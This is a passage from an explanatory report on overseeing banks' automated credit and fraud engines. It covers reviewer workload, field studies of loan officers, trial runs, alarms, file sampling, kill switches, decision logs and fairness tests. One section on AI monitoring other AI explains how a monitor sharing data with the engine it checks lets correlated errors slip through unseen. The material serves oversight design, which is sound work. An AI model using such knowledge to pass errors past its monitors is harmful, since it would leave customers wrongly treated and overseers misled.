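Automation bias in a reviewer is hard to prove from the outside. A manager who sees that an officer agreed with the engine 99% of the time cannot tell whether the officer was inattentive or the engine was right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the EU's rules on human oversight, points out that showing undue influence requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. People often disagree about that when the question is one of fairness. The paper concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove the bias.

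### The number of reviewers a bank would need

Ten minutes is a modest allowance for opening a file, comparing the payslip with the stated income and perhaps looking up an employer. At that rate, 10,000 decisions a day take 100,000 minutes, and a reviewer who works seven hours a day has 420:

10,000 × 10 / 420 ≈ 238

So the bank needs about 240 full-time reviewers at their desks each day. If the engine runs all year and each reviewer works 220 days, the bank has to employ nearly 400.

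A bank that hires 12 reviewers instead can give each decision 30 seconds. That is long enough to read the score and the reason codes, but these come from the engine itself. A reviewer who sees nothing else has no independent grounds for disagreeing, and if the engine misread the payslip, the summary on her screen will probably contain the same mistake. (Whether her approval still counts as human involvement in law is a separate matter.)

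Reviewing only the tenth of cases in the referral band would take about 24 people, and they would still never see a mistaken refusal like Marsh's. For such refusals, the bank needs a way to oversee the engine without reading every file.

### What happened when lenders had more say

Some field evidence on discretion is more encouraging than the European experiment. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, a US company that scores business borrowers. Its clients were suppliers, rather than banks, and they let business customers pay for goods later, which is called trade credit. For each customer, a neural network produced a score and a recommended credit limit. In late 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers an on-screen slider to raise or lower that limit, with instructions to use it to add their expertise and private information.

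The suppliers with the slider departed further from the model's recommendations than the others did, without lending more overall. Over the next two months, their late payments fell by 13% more than the others' did. Nearly all of this improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little information. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

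Where several suppliers were competing for the same customer, discretion made payment worse. Suppliers may have accepted this deliberately to win more business, since those with the slider also saw a much larger rise in orders. The abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), states only that the effects were more pronounced in competitive markets.

Suppliers without the slider could also depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Its two months of follow-up are short even for trade credit, and far too short to judge a four-year personal loan. The researchers had theoretical reasons for their choice of subgroups but did not register it in advance.

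More recent evidence comes from a Chinese small-business lender whose AI decided every application from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought loan officers back, partly because a new cap on interest rates meant it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI recommended whether to lend, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer then met online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee handling the application, and made the final decision.

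The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the company had followed the AI. The average gain was about 0.2% of the amount lent, and the officers made about 43% of the loans less profitable.

Even that small gain is uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the AI's terms. The researchers assumed that each borrower would have been just as likely to default, so the comparison doesn't count any defaults that officers prevented or caused by changing a loan's terms. Most of the difference came from officers lending more than the AI recommended; they also charged lower rates and lent for longer. The data exclude every application that the officers refused.

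A half-hour meeting may be worth its cost for a business loan of 160,000 yuan, but a bank that receives 10,000 applications a day would need more than 700 officers to hold one for each.

### When the reviewer adds the mistake

In some lending, removing people has improved results. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) used a randomised experiment in car lending to compare an algorithm with human underwriters, who decide whether and on what terms to lend. The algorithm's loans were 10.2% more profitable and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complicated ones, which are the cases a bank would most naturally refer to a person.

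This is consistent with the trade credit result, because the car-loan experiment compared people with a machine, whereas the suppliers could see the machine's recommendation and add to it. But the car-loan result does count against the common assumption that people should handle the difficult cases. A telephone call may help when the file leaves out something important. If a case is difficult because the file contains forty relevant numbers, a person will probably weigh them worse than the model does.

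People can also discriminate where a machine would not. During the pandemic, the US Paycheck Protection Program offered small firms government-backed loans through private lenders, which faced no credit risk but chose which firms to serve. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell and co-authors, 2024) found that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from highly automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their loan processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms.

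Removing prejudiced bank staff from the decision is one explanation for the increase, and the pattern across areas supports it. Automation also made small loans cheaper to handle and helped banks reach customers further away, so removing bias can't explain the whole increase. The software mostly processed applications for loans that carried no risk to the lender, but an engine that predicts default from past lending could still reproduce old discrimination. The engine and its reviewer might then both be biased against the same applicant.

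### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, who ran the Mechanical Turk experiments with Chen, later reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. In his view the policies then do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its errors, and when something goes wrong, the front-line employee who missed the error is blamed instead of the people who chose the system. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

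He was writing about governments, but the argument also applies to banks. A director who hears that 12 people review the engine's decisions may ask fewer questions about the engine itself.

One reply is that human review sometimes works, as it did in the trade credit experiment. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan applications in which evaluators and an algorithm working together made better decisions than either did alone. These results refute the claim that human review is always for show, but they don't refute Green's proposal, since a bank that had run such an experiment would have the evidence he asks for.

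Another reply is that catching errors is only part of a reviewer's work. A customer may want somebody who can listen, accept a missing document and correct a decision, and accuracy figures do not measure that. This is a good reason to have staff who handle appeals, but a weaker reason to have someone approve thousands of decisions about customers she never speaks to.

If the rules were removed and not replaced, a bank could drop its reviewers and keep running the same flawed engine with one check fewer. The European researchers share much of Green's scepticism about relying on individual reviewers, but would keep them within a larger system. Their *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) calls for clear guidance on when to override, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases.

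Green's demand for evidence seems like the right standard for any such system. A bank can meet it more easily than most government agencies can, because it already records which decisions its staff changed and eventually learns whether the borrowers repaid.

### Where review helped

Reviewers did best when they had information the model lacked. At the Chinese lender, officers added more value when their notes recorded facts such as a family's willingness to support the borrower or the story behind a lawsuit, and less when they asked again for figures the AI had already processed. One officer told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model".

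*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company that varied how much evaluators knew about applicants and whether they saw the machine's explanations. Evaluators who had both extensive information and explanations brought the default rate significantly below what the machine achieved by itself, and gender gaps shrank too. Neither was enough alone. According to the researchers, the combination made people think again and connect new facts with details that they and the machine had overlooked.

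Wang and colleagues similarly found that evaluators were most useful when the algorithm seemed to contradict itself, as in a hypothetical case where it recommends approval but highlights factors that mostly count against the applicant. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that the gains came from a fairly small number of such corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons did not make them override it much more often, but it did improve their overrides, which approved good applicants who would have been refused without significantly increasing the number of bad loans.

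The Chinese officers also added less value during the busiest hours of the day and on working days around national holidays, which the researchers took as signs of mental fatigue. Depending on the measure, fatigue and distrust of the AI cost between 0.2% and 1.5% of the amount lent. The benefit of the officers' extra information was only 0.2% to 0.5%, so fatigue or distrust could easily cancel it out.

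Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they know. Costello and colleagues assigned the slider at random, so suppliers with and without it should have had equally good information about their customers, but those with it could use that information more freely. Many suppliers needed a Credit2B report to approve a credit limit, and some had to follow its recommendation strictly. The slider changed the figure in the report itself, so an employee could use her own judgement and still have the required paperwork.

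There is less evidence that feedback helps. Professionals interviewed after the European experiment complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well. Without that information, a reviewer can hardly learn when to trust her own judgment. A bank could show each officer how the loans he approved against the engine's advice turned out, but not which applications he and the engine both wrongly refused.

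The Chinese lender tried a version of this in July 2024, when it began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans, including defaults over the previous 12 months, as well as on the number they approved. Afterwards, the officers' extra information added more value, and the damage from personal connections and approval targets fell, but the damage from fatigue and distrust of the AI grew.

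## How can people oversee decisions too numerous to review one by one?

A bank that cannot hire 240 people to read every file can still have a few people monitor the decision engine. Under a human-on-the-loop design, a person monitors refusal rates, alarms and samples of files while the engine runs, and has the authority and practical means to change its limits or switch it off. A human-in-the-loop design would hold every decision until a person approved it.

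People can also approve rules instead of reviewing each decision. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a large international bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An AI agent proposes new detection rules, and analysts, who could not check every signal, approve each rule before it goes live. The system has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and is credited with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in a year, but there is no comparison group to show how much the analysts' approval contributed. A rule can also look sensible and still catch the wrong people, as Bank of America's three indicators did, so banks need to see what a rule or model does to real cases.

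### Trying out a new model

Suppose Helen Marsh's bank wants to replace version 6.3 of its credit model. In a trial run, the engine sends every application to both the old model and the new one. Only the old model's decision takes effect, and the engine records the new model's decision without acting on it. At 3,000 applications a day, 20 days produce 60,000 pairs of decisions (leaving referrals aside):

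| | New model approves | New model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model approves | 34,200 | 1,800 |
| Old model refuses | 1,200 | 22,800 |

The models disagree about 3,000 applicants, or 5%. Reviewers can concentrate on these, because any wrong decision the new model would introduce must be among them. If the 1,800 new refusals include unusually many hospital staff, the bank can find a payslip fault before refusing anyone. A trial run also reveals simpler problems, such as a missing data feed.

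Comparing the two models does not reveal mistakes that both make on the other 57,000 applications, on which they agreed. The trial run also provides incomplete evidence about repayment. The bank lent to the 1,800 people whom only the new model refused, so it will eventually learn whether they repaid, but it cannot learn whether the 1,200 whom only the new model approved would have repaid, because it did not lend to them.

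Bank of America could have tested its fraud filter in a similar way on the claims its staff had already investigated and paid. Where the filter's result differed from the investigators', the bank could have checked which was right before taking the money back from customers.

Testing can stop a bank from launching a model that isn't ready. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives an example in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A large bank expected a machine-learning model to outperform the simpler model it was using in its trading business. Tests showed that the new model did not consistently do better, and that its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the launch and kept the old model.

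If the trial run goes well, Marsh's bank can compare the models on live cases. It randomly assigns 5% of applicants, or 150 a day, to the new model and carries out that model's decisions. Without random assignment, a difference in results might come from the applicants rather than the models. The bank lends to some people whom the old model would have refused and finds out whether they repay.

If 4% of the old model's borrowers default and 5% of the new model's do, the bank needs about 3,900 loans from the new model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (at the usual 5% significance level). At 90 approvals a day, it would make that many loans in about six weeks, but the defaults could take another two years to appear. The bank should also compare profit per application, since a model that refuses more people will usually have fewer defaults. During the comparison, two identical applicants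 can get different answers, so the bank gives up some of the consistency that was a reason to automate.

Gradual release uses the same split to limit the damage. The bank gives the new model 1% of applications, then 10%, then half, and pauses at each stage to check the results. If the model wrongly refuses 5% of applicants and the bank takes a week to notice, about ten people are wrongly refused at the 1% stage, compared with 1,050 at full volume. But a small release also produces little evidence. If the fault affects only hospital staff, who make up 1% of applicants, the new model will process an application from one of them about every three days. A bank that moves to the next stage after a week may have seen only two odd refusals and dismissed them.

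### Limiting what the engine can do alone

Referral by score sends the bank's borderline cases to a person. It misses mistakes with scores far from the cutoff, such as when a broken data feed makes an application look excellent. Some triggers for referral should therefore be independent of the score. For instance, the engine can refer a file when two sources disagree about the applicant's income, or when the decision would freeze the account that receives someone's wages or benefits. A trigger based on consequences will send reviewers many decisions that were correct, but it focuses their time on cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

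A bank can also limit what the engine does without human approval. If the engine may freeze only 200 accounts a day and a faulty update flags 5,000, the other 4,800 customers keep access to their money while an analyst investigates. But if all 5,000 are fraudsters, the cap gives most of them more time. Other limits depend on the type of action. For example, the engine may be allowed to hold a suspect deposit but not freeze a whole account. For AI agents that handle customers' money, the FSB draft suggests approval by one or two people for actions above a certain value.

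Caps do little about small errors that continue for years. Commonwealth Bank's faulty calculator wrongly approved only about six people a day, and no cap that allowed the bank to do normal business would have stopped it.

### Alarms

An alarm compares the engine's recent behaviour with what the bank expects. If Marsh's bank normally refuses 40% of its 3,000 daily applicants, chance alone will move the daily refusal rate by about 0.9 percentage points (one standard deviation). An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off if the rate fell below 37.3% or rose above 42.7%.

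Suppose the engine stops reading the hospital group's payslips and refuses all 30 of its staff who apply each day, instead of the usual 12. The overall refusal rate rises only from 40% to 40.6%, which doesn't set off the alarm. An alarm on the hospital group alone would go off on the first day, because the increase is almost seven standard deviations. But the bank doesn't know in advance which group to watch. If it sets alarms on 500 groups, it can expect more than one false alarm a day, and staff who have to investigate them every morning may start to ignore the alarms.

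A second kind of alarm looks at the data going into the engine. Lenders often use the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each band of a variable now with the share when the bank built the model:

index = sum over all bands of (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

If a data feed fails, the engine might record 30% of applicants as having no balance on their cards, when the share used to be 10%. With two bands, "no balance" and "some balance", the population stability index is 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.1) − 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.27. Many lenders treat anything above 0.25 as a major shift. The alarm can go off within a day, long before any borrower misses a payment. It doesn't show whether the feed broke or the mix of applicants really changed, so somebody still has to check.

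The FSB draft says banks should preferably set such thresholds before they see the results. This is sensible because a manager who first sees a refusal rate of 43% can easily persuade herself that it is normal.

Both kinds of alarm detect change, so they miss a fault that has been there from the start, like the one in Commonwealth Bank's calculator. A set of made-up applications with known correct answers can catch this kind of fault, but only if somebody thought to test for it. Every night, for example, the bank could submit an application that lists 1,400 in rent. If the calculator shows the rent as zero, something is wrong.

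### How many files should the bank check?

Reviewing a random sample of decisions can reveal faults that nobody anticipated. The bank selects some of its refusals at random, and reviewers decide each case again from the original documents, preferably without seeing the engine's answer.

If a share p of refusals are wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen refusal is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that all n files in the sample are correct is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of including at least one wrong refusal, the bank needs:

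n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong refusal, a reviewer needs to read a random sample of 149 refusals if 2% are wrong, or 2,995 if 0.1% are wrong. The total number of refusals hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample. At ten minutes a file and seven hours a day, one reviewer could read 149 files in about three and a half working days, while 2,995 would take her about 71.

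These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only half, a 2% error rate looks like 1%, and the bank must review 299 files instead of 149. The bank can estimate what share of errors its reviewers recognise by slipping files with known errors into the sample.

Even if a sample of 149 contains no errors, the engine's true error rate could still be just under 2%. At 1,200 refusals a day, that would mean nearly 24 people wrongly refused every day. One error in 149 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 3.7%. That error is more useful for finding similar ones than for estimating the rate. Once the reviewer knows that the engine misread a payslip, she can search for other payslips in the same format.

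Random samples often miss faults that affect a small group. For example, a fault might make the engine refuse every applicant from an employer with only three applicants a day. A random sample of 149 refusals has about a 20% chance of including someone refused because of the fault. If reviewers read five refusals from each employer, they have about a 99% chance of finding one at this employer. That sample would overrepresent small employers, so the bank would have to reweight the results to estimate its overall error rate.

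Neither sample can show whether Marsh would have repaid. Reviewers can find a misread document or a misapplied rule, but a refusal that followed the bank's policy will look correct. To learn whether applicants like Marsh would repay, the bank would have to lend to a few of them at random. If each loan were the size of Marsh's and had a 12% chance of default, 100 such loans would lose the bank about 26,000 on average. About 12 of the borrowers would default, which would harm them too.

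### Stopping the engine

Some alarms are serious enough that the bank should stop the engine first and investigate afterwards. This stop can be automatic: when a figure passes its limit, a monitoring program changes a setting so that the loan system no longer acts on the engine's output. New applications go to a fallback, and the program alerts a manager. The engine stays off until a named person has seen the test cases pass and approves a restart.

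Choosing a fallback for a faulty model is the hard part. If Marsh's bank sends all 3,000 daily applications to its ten loan officers, they can read only 300 in total, and the backlog grows by 2,700 a day. The bank could return to the previous version of the model, which works if the fault is in the new version but not if both versions use the same broken data feed. It could also let the engine approve clear cases under older, stricter rules, while telling the other applicants to expect a delay.

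Payments cannot wait for an officer to review them. If the fraud engine stops, the bank has to choose between releasing payments unchecked, which helps fraudsters, and blocking them, which may leave customers unable to buy food. A partial stop could reduce both harms by releasing small payments to people the customer has paid before and holding the rest.

The AI Consortium, a group of experts from banks, technology companies and universities that the Bank of England and the FCA convene, has discussed this problem. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, some members worried that shutting down a system with a kill switch could impede payments across the financial system. They also noted that AI may act too quickly for traditional ways of escalating a problem to a person.

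By June, one of the consortium's working groups had proposed a four-step response to failure, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for that month. A firm identifies the type of failure, finds the signals that reveal it, decides the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and applies controls that it defined in advance. For the payslip fault, the signal might be a jump in refusals at one employer. The minimum evidence might be a comparison of ten payslips with the incomes the engine read from them. The control might be to refer every applicant from that employer automatically, which would let the rest of the engine keep running.

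A command to stop an engine may not work if nobody has tested it. Bank of America took two months to notice that its freezes were not taking effect, and a failed stop command could also go unnoticed. In a response to the FSB's draft, Stephen T, an individual respondent, asked for a time target for switching off high-risk agents, along with regular exercises like those banks already hold for disaster recovery. Another respondent, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposed measuring how long a firm needs to detect, contain and reverse a wrong action. A bank's directors would learn more from these figures than from a statement that it has a kill switch.

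### Reversing decisions and repaying customers

Stopping the engine doesn't help the people it has already wrongly refused. To find them, the bank reruns every decision the fault could have affected, using the corrected engine and the original data, and looks for outcomes that change. Marsh's bank handles 270,000 applications in ninety days, and a computer can rerun them far faster than people could reread them.

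The bank then has to put each customer, as far as possible, in the position she would have been in without the error. If it wrongly refused Marsh, it could offer her the loan and ask the credit bureau to remove the search from her record. By then she might have borrowed the 9,000 elsewhere at 14% instead of 10%, which would cost her about 850 more over four years. The bank can calculate that loss only if it knows about the other loan. It could pay everyone a standard amount and let those who lost more claim the difference, as Bank of America had to do. If customers had to apply for the payment, many would miss out, because people wrongly refused by an engine often don't know it.

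A bank can repay the customers it harmed only if it correctly identifies them, and Wells Fargo's first count of the borrowers it had failed was far too low. By the time a bank has the right count, some harm is beyond repair, because the bank can't easily return a house it has sold. A bank can reduce such harm by making the engine's first action easy to undo, for instance by holding a payment for an hour before rejecting it.

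### Is human-in-the-loop review still workable?

Many banks have doubts about human-in-the-loop review, particularly for agents. In late 2025, the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers about what was slowing their use of AI. According to its summary, published in February 2026, the rise of agentic AI challenged the idea of a human-in-the-loop, and several participants said risk management should put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails for the behaviour of whole systems. These firms would have to pay for the reviewers, so they have a financial interest in needing fewer of them, but the number of files to review supports their view.

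In the February minutes, members of the AI Consortium also expected human-in-the-loop review to become strained as firms moved agents from the back office to dealing with markets. According to the Bank of England's June minutes, such review "may not be practical in all contexts", and members suggested more use of wargaming, in which a firm simulates failures to see how its systems respond. Wargaming can test whether the automatic stop works, but it cannot correct a decision about an actual customer. It could replace some routine approvals, but firms would still need the sampling and the appeals.

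The FSB's June draft listed human approval of every decision as one of several forms of oversight, suited to cases where accuracy matters more than speed. The others included human-on-the-loop monitoring, kill switches, and "human-in-command", in which people decide how much autonomy a system has and set its guardrails. The draft said the people involved in any form of oversight should have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

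The main industry response came in July from the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large financial firms. GFMA (2026) asked the FSB not to suggest that every use of AI needs human oversight. It argued that automated controls might work as well as manual review for lower-risk and internal uses, and be easier to sustain. It also wanted the FSB to judge oversight by whether it works in practice rather than by whether a review step formally exists.

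That last point is hard to dispute, given how badly some reviewers perform. But it applies to automated controls too, and a bank that replaces its reviewers with alarms should have to show that the alarms find errors. GFMA's case for lighter oversight is also limited to lower-risk uses, which it contrasts with those that are highly material or affect customers. A loan refusal or an account freeze plainly affects a customer. The main difficulty is that GFMA wants each firm to develop its own way of assessing how material a use is, which would let a bank decide that its engine for cutting credit limits needs little human attention.

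The FSB's final report, published on 15 October 2026, strengthened the draft's advice on agents, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The FSB calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. It also warned that agents "do not reason like humans" and dropped the draft's advice to treat them as "synthetic employees", to which GFMA had objected.

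The final report still doesn't recommend that a person approve everything. DIGIT's *12 steps to safer AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes its 12 practices as voluntary and recommends human oversight in proportion to a system's risks, complexity and autonomy. The new triggers resemble the referral rules in a credit engine and have the same weakness. If an agent misclassifies a payment as routine, the payment may never be sent for approval, unless the trigger depends on something the agent can't misjudge, such as the amount.

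### AI that monitors other AI

When people can't review every decision, a monitoring model could read each refusal alongside the applicant's documents and send the doubtful ones to a person. The FSB accepted this in principle in its June draft, writing that monitoring may in some cases have to be continuous or done by AI, with institutions and individuals still accountable for the results. The reason, according to The Asian Banker, is that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. Some securities regulators are experimenting with the same idea under the name "AI as a judge".

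Neither the Reuters report nor DIGIT's mentions AI monitoring in its account of the final version, so the June draft is the clearer guide to the FSB's thinking on it. The wording may have changed since then. The stronger advice in October suggests that a monitoring model shouldn't replace human approval where the risks are high.

The main objection to a monitor is that it may share the faults of the engine it checks. Suppose an engine makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and the monitor misses 10% of them. If it misses them at random, about ten mistakes get through. But if half of the mistakes come from a payslip reader that both systems use, the monitor receives the same wrong income as the engine and passes all 50 of those. It also misses about five of the others, so about 55 get through. The bank might still believe that the monitor catches 90% of mistakes if it tested the monitor on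 other kinds.

A monitor bought from a different supplier may still miss the same errors as the model it checks. According to the Bank of England's February minutes, consortium members noted that shared dependencies can cause correlated failures within and between firms "even where the underlying AI models differ". They were discussing operational failures, but the same problem arises when a monitor and the model it checks both read the same faulty bureau record. Benchmarking is most helpful, according to the FSB draft, when the second model uses different data or methods. A monitor that reads the original payslip might catch the misread income, and a simple count of refusals by employer would catch it without reading any payslips.

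A bank can also test the monitor by planting 200 known mistakes of various kinds among real cases, counting how many of each kind the monitor flags, and having people check a random sample of the decisions it passed. If the monitor catches 95% of the wrongly applied rules but only 20% of the misread payslips, the bank still needs people to check the payslip readings.

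## What records and tests let an auditor check the decisions?

Suppose an auditor draws Helen Marsh's refusal in a random sample a year later and wants to know whether the engine applied the bank's policy to her correctly. Nobody at the bank saw the case, so the auditor has to work from the decision log and can check only what the bank chose to store there.

### What a decision log must hold

To reconstruct Marsh's refusal, the auditor would need these entries:

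| Entry | Marsh's refusal | What the auditor can't check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Income 31,000, 7 months in job, and the rest of the request | Whether the engine altered the customer's own figures |
| Data fetched, with source and time | The full bureau report, fetched on 9 October 2026 at 14:02:07 | Whether an error came from the bureau or the bank |
| Features calculated from the data | 93% of card limits in use, 3 recent applications | Whether the engine read the report correctly |
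| Versions | Model 6.3, policy 2026-10-02, cut-off 0.08 | Which formula and rules applied that day |
| Results | Passed every rule, default probability 0.12 | Whether a rule or the model led to the refusal |
| Reasons | R14 and R31 | Whether the letter matched the decision |
| Action taken | File closed, letter sent, 30-day block set | Whether the decision took effect |
| Override | None | Who changed the decision, when and why |

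A log needs to record the inputs as received. If it held only the figures that Commonwealth Bank's faulty calculator used, customers whose rent the calculator left out would look like people who lived rent-free. The action needs its own entry because it can differ from the decision. For two months, Bank of America's filter flagged accounts for freezes that never took effect, and a log of decisions alone would have shown those accounts as frozen.

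Cases referred to a person need fuller records. *Record Keeping*, an engineering guide from the appliedAI Institute, recommends logging users' changes along with inputs, outputs and timestamps. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confused roles or poor oversight. For a loan officer's referral queue, a fuller log might record which documents the officer opened and for how long. It could show that he approved a loan after five seconds without opening the payslip, which would be hard to call a review, though it wouldn't prove automation bias.

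### Replaying a decision

With a complete log, the bank can replay a decision by running the stored inputs through the stored versions of the model and rules, then comparing the result with the one on record. If Marsh's replay returns 0.12 and "REFUSE", the auditor has good evidence that the log is complete and that the engine worked as recorded. If it returns 0.09, either the log is missing something that influenced the decision, or somebody has since changed the log or the model.

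Replay fails if the bank didn't save the bureau report. Suppose the bank kept only a reference number and fetches a new report a year later. Marsh has paid off her cards by then, so the model returns 0.05 and the original refusal looks like a mistake. Even with the right report, the engine may count "applications in the past six weeks" from the date of the replay and find none, so the bank also has to set the engine's clock back to the date of the original decision.

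A bank that rents its model may have only the version number. If the supplier has replaced version 6.3 on its own servers, the bank can't run Marsh's data through the old version unless the contract requires the supplier to keep old versions available.

A bank can replay every decision the following night instead of waiting for an audit, because replay needs no human reader. The bank would then find a missing data source while it could still recover the data.

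A successful replay doesn't show that the decision was right. Commonwealth Bank's calculator would have entered the same zero every time, so only a rerun with a corrected calculator could reveal the wrong approvals.

### How long must a bank keep the records?

In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending. CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires lenders to keep consumer credit records for 25 months after notifying the applicant of a decision. These records include the application, the notice, the statement of reasons, and any other recorded information used to evaluate the applicant. For business credit, the period is usually 12 months but can be as short as 60 days for larger firms. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep everything until the matter ends.

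CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, the official commentary on that section, lets a lender keep only the items entered from a written application if its computer decides on those items alone. Marsh's engine also used a bureau report, which seems to fall under "other written or recorded information". Neither the section nor the commentary mentions model versions or cut-offs, so a bank could probably comply and still be unable to reproduce any of its refusals.

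Twenty-five months is also short compared with how long the faults auditors look for can last. Marsh's bank counts defaults over two years, so it could delete the inputs about a month after it learned how a loan turned out. Commonwealth Bank's error lasted about 50 months, so a bank that deleted its records after 25 months would have lost about half of the affected cases.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess creditworthiness as "high-risk". *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It lists minimum contents for these records only for certain biometric systems, so developers of credit systems have to work out which events are relevant.

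Article 26 of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for developers (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, so the period for a bank will depend largely on that law.

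These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It moved the start date for creditworthiness systems to 2 December 2027 (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

Privacy is a better reason than cost to delete logs early, since each log contains a detailed financial history that a thief could use. A bank can limit that risk by storing names separately and restricting who can reconnect them to the logs. Storage should cost little. At 3,000 applications a day, 25 months of logs come to about 2.3 million, which would all fit on a laptop if each takes up 50 kilobytes.

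### The repayments a bank never sees

Replay can't test whether the model's predictions are accurate, and repayment records cover only the people the bank lent to. Marsh's bank approves 1,800 of its 3,000 daily applicants. Suppose 4% of those approved default, and the model predicted an average default rate of 20% for the 1,200 refused. The true rate for those 1,200 might be 20% or 10%, and the bank's records would be the same either way. An engine that approved only the hundred safest applicants a day would have a very low default rate but wrongly refuse many people.

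The missing outcomes also distort the next model. If the bank has long refused people who were new in their jobs unless the rest of their file was excellent, its records contain only a few such borrowers, who were unusually creditworthy. A model fitted to those records may underestimate the risk of lending to other people who are new in their jobs.

The most reliable remedy is to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would refuse. A large enough trial can show whether the model's predictions are right. Suppose the bank lends to 400 applicants with predicted default probabilities of around 12%. If the model is right, about 48 will default, and chance will usually keep the number between 35 and 61. If their true default rate is 7%, the bank should see about 28 defaults. On the earlier profit and loss figures, the bank would lose about 105,000 on the trial at a 12% default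 rate, but would earn an average of about 64 per loan at 7%. If the true rate is 7% and 200 such people apply every day, the bank has been giving up about 4.6 million a year by refusing them.

The bank can vary the share of would-be refusals it approves at random according to their risk. For example, it could approve one in 20 applicants just above the risk cut-off and one in 200 of the riskiest, then count each borrower from the first group as 20 people and each from the second as 200. The log has to record that the approval was random and its probability, or a later auditor will mistake these loans for errors.

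Smaller loans would reduce the harm to borrowers who default, but being able to repay 1,000 is weak evidence that someone can repay 9,000.

Cheaper methods rely on stronger assumptions. The bank can check bureau records to see whether people it refused borrowed elsewhere and repaid, but those who found another lender were probably better risks than those who didn't. It can also use borrowers with similar files to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, a technique called reject inference. This works only if refused and approved applicants with similar files behave alike, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. A past change in the cut-off is more useful. If the bank raised it from 8% to 10% for three months last year, loans to applicants between those two levels show how people just above today's cut-off repaid.

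### A fairness test

An auditor can compare approval rates between groups without knowing who would have repaid. Suppose the bank approved 1,200 of 2,000 white applicants, or 60%, and 450 of 1,000 Black applicants, or 45%. The ratio is:

45% / 60% = 0.75

A common rule of thumb, borrowed from US employment law, treats a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a sign of possible discrimination. This bank's ratio is below 0.8, and the bank would have had to approve 480 of the 1,000 Black applicants to reach it.

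The ratio can mislead when the groups are small. With 20 applicants in each group, 12 approvals against 9 would also give 0.75, and chance could easily explain the difference. With the larger numbers above, the gap is almost eight standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. A bank that approves 96% of one group and 80% of another passes with a ratio of 0.83, although it refuses the second group five times as often.

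Auditors often don't know which group an applicant belongs to. US lenders generally may not ask about race on a personal loan application, so analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses. If a fifth of the people they label as white are Black, and a fifth of those they label as Black are white, the measured approval rates become 57% and 48%. The ratio rises to 0.84, so the bank passes the test because of labelling errors. In the EU, the Digital Omnibus has extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain kinds of bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

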